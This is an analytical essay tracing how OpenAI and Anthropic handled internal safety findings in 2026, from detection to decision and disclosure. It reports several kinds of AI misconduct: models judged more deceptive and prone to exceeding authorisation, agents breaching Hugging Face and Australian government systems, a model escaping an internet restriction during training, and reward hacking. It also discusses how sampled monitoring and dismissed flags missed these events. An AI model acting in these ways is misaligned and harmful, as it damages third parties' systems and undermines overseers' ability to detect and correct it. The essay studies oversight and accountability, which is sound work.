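AIWI has invited employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to take an anonymous survey about raising concerns. The survey asks what stops them from speaking up and how their companies evaluate what they report. It includes trivial questions that only employees of these companies should be able to answer, to filter out impostors. AIWI plans to publish a report.

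Because employees choose whether to take part, even honest answers could give a misleading result. In a company of 1,000 people, 200 might have withheld a concern. If 20% of them and 5% of their colleagues answered the survey, AIWI would receive 40 responses from each group. Half the respondents would say they had withheld a concern, although the true share was 20%. The survey could also underestimate the share if the people most afraid to speak at work were afraid to fill in the form.

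## Decisions of 2026 traced from finding to outcome

Few of the staff who criticised their leaders named a finding and followed it to a decision. For several decisions in 2026, enough dates are public for outsiders to try to trace one to the other. They need to know when someone in the company found the problem, when its leaders learned of it, when they acted and when they told the people affected. These dates can help them tell whether a delay came from poor detection, slow internal reporting or leaders choosing to wait.

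### A model OpenAI decided not to release

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, in October 2026, but said on 28 September that it would not. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that internal tests had found the model more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to exceed what it was authorised to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two unidentified safety evaluations.

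The findings evidently reached people outside the safety team and changed a launch. None of these reports says when the tests took place, when Altman heard the results or who made the decision. Jain explained the decision in public, but that doesn't show that Jain made it. Under OpenAI's published framework, the chief executive or his designate decides. Outsiders can't compare the testers' notes with what Altman read, so they can't tell whether the findings reached him unaltered.

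Some people at OpenAI probably had reason to want the launch. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the new model was better at finishing difficult tasks, and the decision not to launch it came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference. But the company had already released GPT-6 Astra, so it gave up an upgrade rather than its main product, and it kept refining the underlying model.

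The decision also came at a time of great outside pressure. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that on 20 September a different OpenAI model got around a restriction on internet access during training. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 25 September and paused training, evaluation and some uses of its most capable models. Days earlier, Australia's prime minister had revealed that an OpenAI agent had breached government websites. A leader concerned only with the company's reputation might also have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra that week.

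The 20 September incident is one of the few cases with times for both the alarm and the response. A monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. An automatic alert avoids the first human summary, the step where the team lead in the invented example dropped the 15% figure. Someone still had to decide to stop the run, and OpenAI could learn more from those two and a half hours than outsiders can. A rule like the one on aircraft carriers would have saved time if the person who saw the alert had to find a manager with the authority to act, but it would have saved less if staff spent the time checking whether the alert was real.

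In an earlier case, OpenAI said on 7 August that, after internal evaluations, it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra had critical cyber capabilities (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Because of this finding, the company expanded its safety tests and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. It later released the model.

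OpenAI's published framework includes a "Critical" level, so staff and leaders knew in advance that such a result would need a response. The framework published in 2025 set no comparable level for deception. If that was still true in September, the testers of GPT-6.1 Astra persuaded leaders without a published threshold to cite. But OpenAI was rewriting the framework by then and may already have applied a new rule internally.

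### Pauses at Anthropic

The most precisely dated decision is Anthropic's halt to its cyber evaluations, which test how well a model can attack computer systems. The dates come from the company's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

- On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during an evaluation.
- On 23 July, Anthropic began to review the records of its own evaluations. It found signs that a model might have reached the internet and stopped all cyber evaluations that day.
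- On 24 July, it identified three incidents in which models had gained access to the real systems of other organisations.
- On 27 July, it notified those organisations and Irregular, the company that had provided the test environments.
- On 30 July, it published its account.

Anthropic stopped the tests on suspicion, before it had confirmed a single incident. By contrast, the engineers at Thiokol and NASA had to prove danger before managers would act. Either Anthropic's reviewers could stop the tests themselves, or they could reach within hours someone who could. But pausing tests hurts a company less than missing a launch, so the speed of this decision is weak evidence of how leaders would treat a similar suspicion the day before a release.

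Anthropic also paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks in simulated settings, called environments, and receives rewards for completing them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, reports that the company paused training in the higher-risk environments for several weeks and had since resumed most of it. The paper does not give the exact dates or the name of the person who ordered the pause.

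Anthropic may have already paused some training when it was telling the public that it had no need to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), published on 19 August, contrasted OpenAI's newly announced pause with Anthropic's insistence, days earlier, that its safety measures were solid enough. Less than two weeks later, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic had paused work too. Anyone comparing the two companies in mid-August would have thought that only OpenAI had halted training.

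Two of Anthropic's earlier decisions are better evidence that findings can influence leaders, because the company made them before the July incidents. In February, staff noticed that a model called Mythos Preview was learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier version. In April, it froze all changes to its main training environments for about a month, because teams were producing them faster than the company could check them. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments and reinstated them only once they were fixed. Anthropic described both decisions only in August, when it had reason to show that it had been careful, but it is unlikely to have made them to get good publicity months later. Both decisions also had practical benefits, since badly designed training produces a worse model.

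The company's security team seems to have had even more influence that spring. In early April, it directed a company-wide effort to strengthen defences, which took priority over research where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams paused most new features. By Anthropic's account, this strategic decision about resources began with staff whose job was to reduce risk. The account doesn't cover how the team got that authority or whether executives had already wanted the same thing.

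Companies rarely admit that their own staff filtered out warnings, but Anthropic does so in the same post. Automated monitors flagged some training environments as faulty, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false positives, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic doesn't say how often this happened, but it reports that by spring its checking system was under strain and people had to judge each flagged environment. Reviewers with a long queue can dismiss doubtful flags even if they have no fear of the chief executive. Anthropic responded by tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. This makes reviewers' decisions easier to check, but it adds to the queue unless the monitors also become more accurate.

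### Why incidents from April came to light in July

The earliest of Anthropic's three incidents took place in April, so between 84 and 113 days passed before the company began its review on 23 July. It took one day to identify all three incidents and three more days, including a weekend, to contact the affected organisations. Almost all of the delay was therefore in detection. The records had been in the company's files, but Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew the test machines could reach the internet.

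No report was suppressed, because nobody had written one. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but it generally used software to review only a sample of the records afterwards. The eventual review covered 141,006 test runs, six of which were involved in the incidents. The table shows the probability that random samples of different sizes would have included at least one of the six.

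| Share of runs in the sample | Chance of including at least one of the six |
|---|---|
| 1% | 6% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 98% |

Even then, the software would have had to identify the problem. A direct line from testers to the board would have made no difference at this stage, but more money for monitoring might have. The incidents are therefore relevant to how leaders divide resources, though they don't show that leaders had refused a request for more money.

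The cause was partly a division of labour between two companies. Anthropic wrote the models' instructions on the understanding that the test machines were sealed off, but Irregular provided environments from which the models could reach the internet. This resembles Vaughan's structural secrecy, except that the boundary was between a company and its supplier. Anthropic's security effort in April did not fix the problem, and the company acknowledges that it missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners.

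Anthropic could not rely on its other tests instead. In a later assessment of the incidents, it wrote that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". A chief executive who had read every audit in full would have had no more warning than one who had read only summaries.

Anthropic began to look because OpenAI had disclosed a failure of its own. It acted two days after that disclosure, though Anthropic's own records had prompted no action for about three months. Public incident reports can therefore inform leaders about their own companies as well as their rivals, a benefit that a company might overlook when it weighs the embarrassment of disclosure.

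### Twelve weeks before Australia knew

In June, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, did not know about the access until OpenAI told it in September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from nearly 100 pages of government emails and text messages, which a minister released on 23 November at a senator's request.

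| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opened the files | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed an address for tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia staff noticed the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirmed the weakness and took the site offline | 88 |
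| 17 September | The agency briefed the responsible minister's advisers | 90 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office heard | 92 |

OpenAI took up to 54 of the 83 days before its email to detect the breach. Its security team found the breach while reviewing billions of past test and training runs, a review OpenAI began after the attack on Hugging Face, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). People at the company then knew about the breach for at least 29 days before the email was sent.

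Jason Kwon, now OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained those weeks to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes him as saying "We wanted to understand more of the facts" before talking to those affected. His answer describes a choice about when to disclose. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also said people had treated the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts.

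His second explanation leaves open who made the choice. If the security team told executives by 12 August and they agreed to wait, internal reporting worked and the executives were at fault. But the team may instead have treated the breach as a routine software weakness to be settled with another technical team, and mentioned it to executives only later. That would resemble Mulloy's silence about the O-rings, which he considered a matter for his own level. A rule requiring staff to tell the chief executive of any breach of a government system would help only in the second case.

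The wording of the email may have added a few more days of delay. OpenAI described a "security vulnerability", although it also explained that its model had used the vulnerability to read files. Services Australia first spent several days checking whether the vulnerability was real, then rated the incident's impact as low. On 19 September, its chief information security officer told a minister's adviser that the agency had not yet contacted Australia's AI Safety Institute because it had concentrated on verifying and fixing the problem.

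The news took nine days to get from a public inbox to the prime minister's office, although Services Australia had no obvious reason to hide an American company's mistake. Some delay is normal while staff check a claim. But OpenAI, which had its own records of what the agent had done, took at least three times as long to send its first message.

Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would now notify those affected even before it fully understood an incident. In the week before the hearing, it had alerted the New South Wales government to another breach within 48 hours. He attributed the speed to monitoring that raised an alarm during the test, so faster detection explains at least part of the improvement. The new disclosure policy probably contributed too, but one quick notification, sent shortly before the inquiry questioned the company, can't show how OpenAI will behave under less scrutiny.

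### Brockman's second $25 million

Some decisions depend on staff opinion rather than test results. Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million in 2025 to Leading the Future, a political group that supports pro-AI candidates for Congress. The group said the couple would give another $25 million in 2026, but they have not. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, attributes this to OpenAI's staff, though the dates support a weaker claim.

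| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| February | Leading the Future said it would receive the second gift by the end of March |
| End of March | The money had not arrived |
| May | Employees questioned Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, about the company's links to the group |
| 1 June | OpenAI declared that no outside political group spoke for it |
| About 11 June | Brockman told staff that he had "no plans to donate more at this time" |
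| 30 September | The New York Times reported his message |

*Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) quotes more of the message, in which Brockman wrote that he felt terrible that the group had become "so much of a distraction for people here". This is direct evidence that staff reactions mattered to him. But the payment was already more than a month late when employees confronted Lehane, so their objections might have begun earlier, or Brockman might have hesitated for his own reasons. In a May interview, he said he did not agree with all of the group's spending. Guardrails Alliance, a rival political group to which some OpenAI employees planned to give more than $200,000, credited pressure from inside and outside the company, although it had an interest in making such pressure look effective.

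Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* describes the May meeting as tense, based on one employee's account. OpenAI's statement of 1 June pleased several researchers, but it omitted that Lehane had helped advise on setting up Leading the Future, which journalists had already reported. OpenAI says that he has no current involvement and that the company has never funded the group. However, an executive at one of the group's affiliates had named OpenAI among his funders in a text message in May. The researchers who welcomed the statement had won a public clarification, but they may have lacked some of the information they needed to judge it.

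Information flowed down to employees unusually well in two respects. Kwon gave them a preview of the June statement, and Brockman told them about the money more than three months before the public found out. His message to staff leaked to the news after 111 days, which gives some support to leaders who fear leaks, but by then the news could do little to affect a decision he had made in June.

The employees may also have influenced OpenAI's position on an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. They objected to the company's support for the bill, and within weeks OpenAI dropped its support and endorsed a stronger bill. But Curi reports other explanations for the company's shift on regulation, including political backlash, and the order of events can't rule them out.

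Even if staff did stop the second gift, the political spending they objected to continued. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reported on 21 October that Leading the Future was spending millions to influence at least 48 races for Congress. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders had given it $50 million, and it still had Brockman's first $25 million. Staff could have affected the second gift because it was still pending when they spoke up, but the first had already been made.

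### A lost pledge and a leaked bill

When Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it removed its pledge to pause. Such a pledge commits leaders in advance to stopping if a finding is bad enough. Without one, a researcher with an alarming result has to persuade them that it is real and then that it justifies stopping. Anthropic still froze its training environments in April and paused some of them in the summer, but at its leaders' discretion.

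Outsiders can't tell from the change of text alone whether safety staff proposed, accepted or opposed it. To tell whether staff had a say, outsiders would need the date staff first saw a draft and any objections they made.

The draft federal bill that Anthropic promoted privately is easier to follow, because it leaked and the company promised to rewrite part of it after critics objected. According to Wiblin, the revision appears to let states set standards for model evaluators and regulate emergency shut-off mechanisms. He thinks states still couldn't halt a model's training or use themselves, which is the power he considers most important. The objections came from outside the company and possibly also from within it, so we can't tell from the rewrite how much influence Anthropic's own staff had.

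### Which decisions become public

Companies have more reason to announce restraint than to announce that they overruled a warning. Suppose a company receives 20 alarming findings in a year. Its leaders act on four and announce all four. They proceed despite the other 16, and two of those leak. Outsiders then know of six cases, and the leaders acted in four of them, or 67%, even though they acted on only 20% of all the findings.

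Public cases can also understate how often leaders act on warnings. Anthropic did not describe its February rollback until August, and its spokesperson mentioned the delayed pretraining to Mills but, by her account, did not identify the model or the finding behind the delay. If a company keeps three of its four acts of restraint private while journalists uncover ten of the 16 overruled warnings, outsiders will see leaders act in one case out of 11, when the true figure is four out of 20. Counting public cases therefore can't establish how often leaders listen, even if more of them are collected.

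The effect of a finding is also hard to separate from the effect of the scandal around it. The OpenAI pauses traced here all came after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's leaders might have taken the test results just as seriously without the attack, or the attack might have made them listen to staff they had previously ignored. Anthropic's decisions in February and April are more useful for separating the two, although the only account of them is the company's own.

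Even cases of delay may be known only because the company disclosed them. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach if OpenAI had not sent its email. By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents and was still reviewing records back to November 2025. A company that discloses an incident unusually slowly can look worse than one that has not searched its records at all.

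The Australian case also shows that what the public can learn depends on who can demand documents. Because a senator asked for the government's papers, the public can read a text message that a minister's adviser sent at 4.24 on a Saturday afternoon. For OpenAI, the timeline shows only that the security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. It omits the date the team told an executive, so readers cannot tell whether reporting was slow or someone decided to wait.
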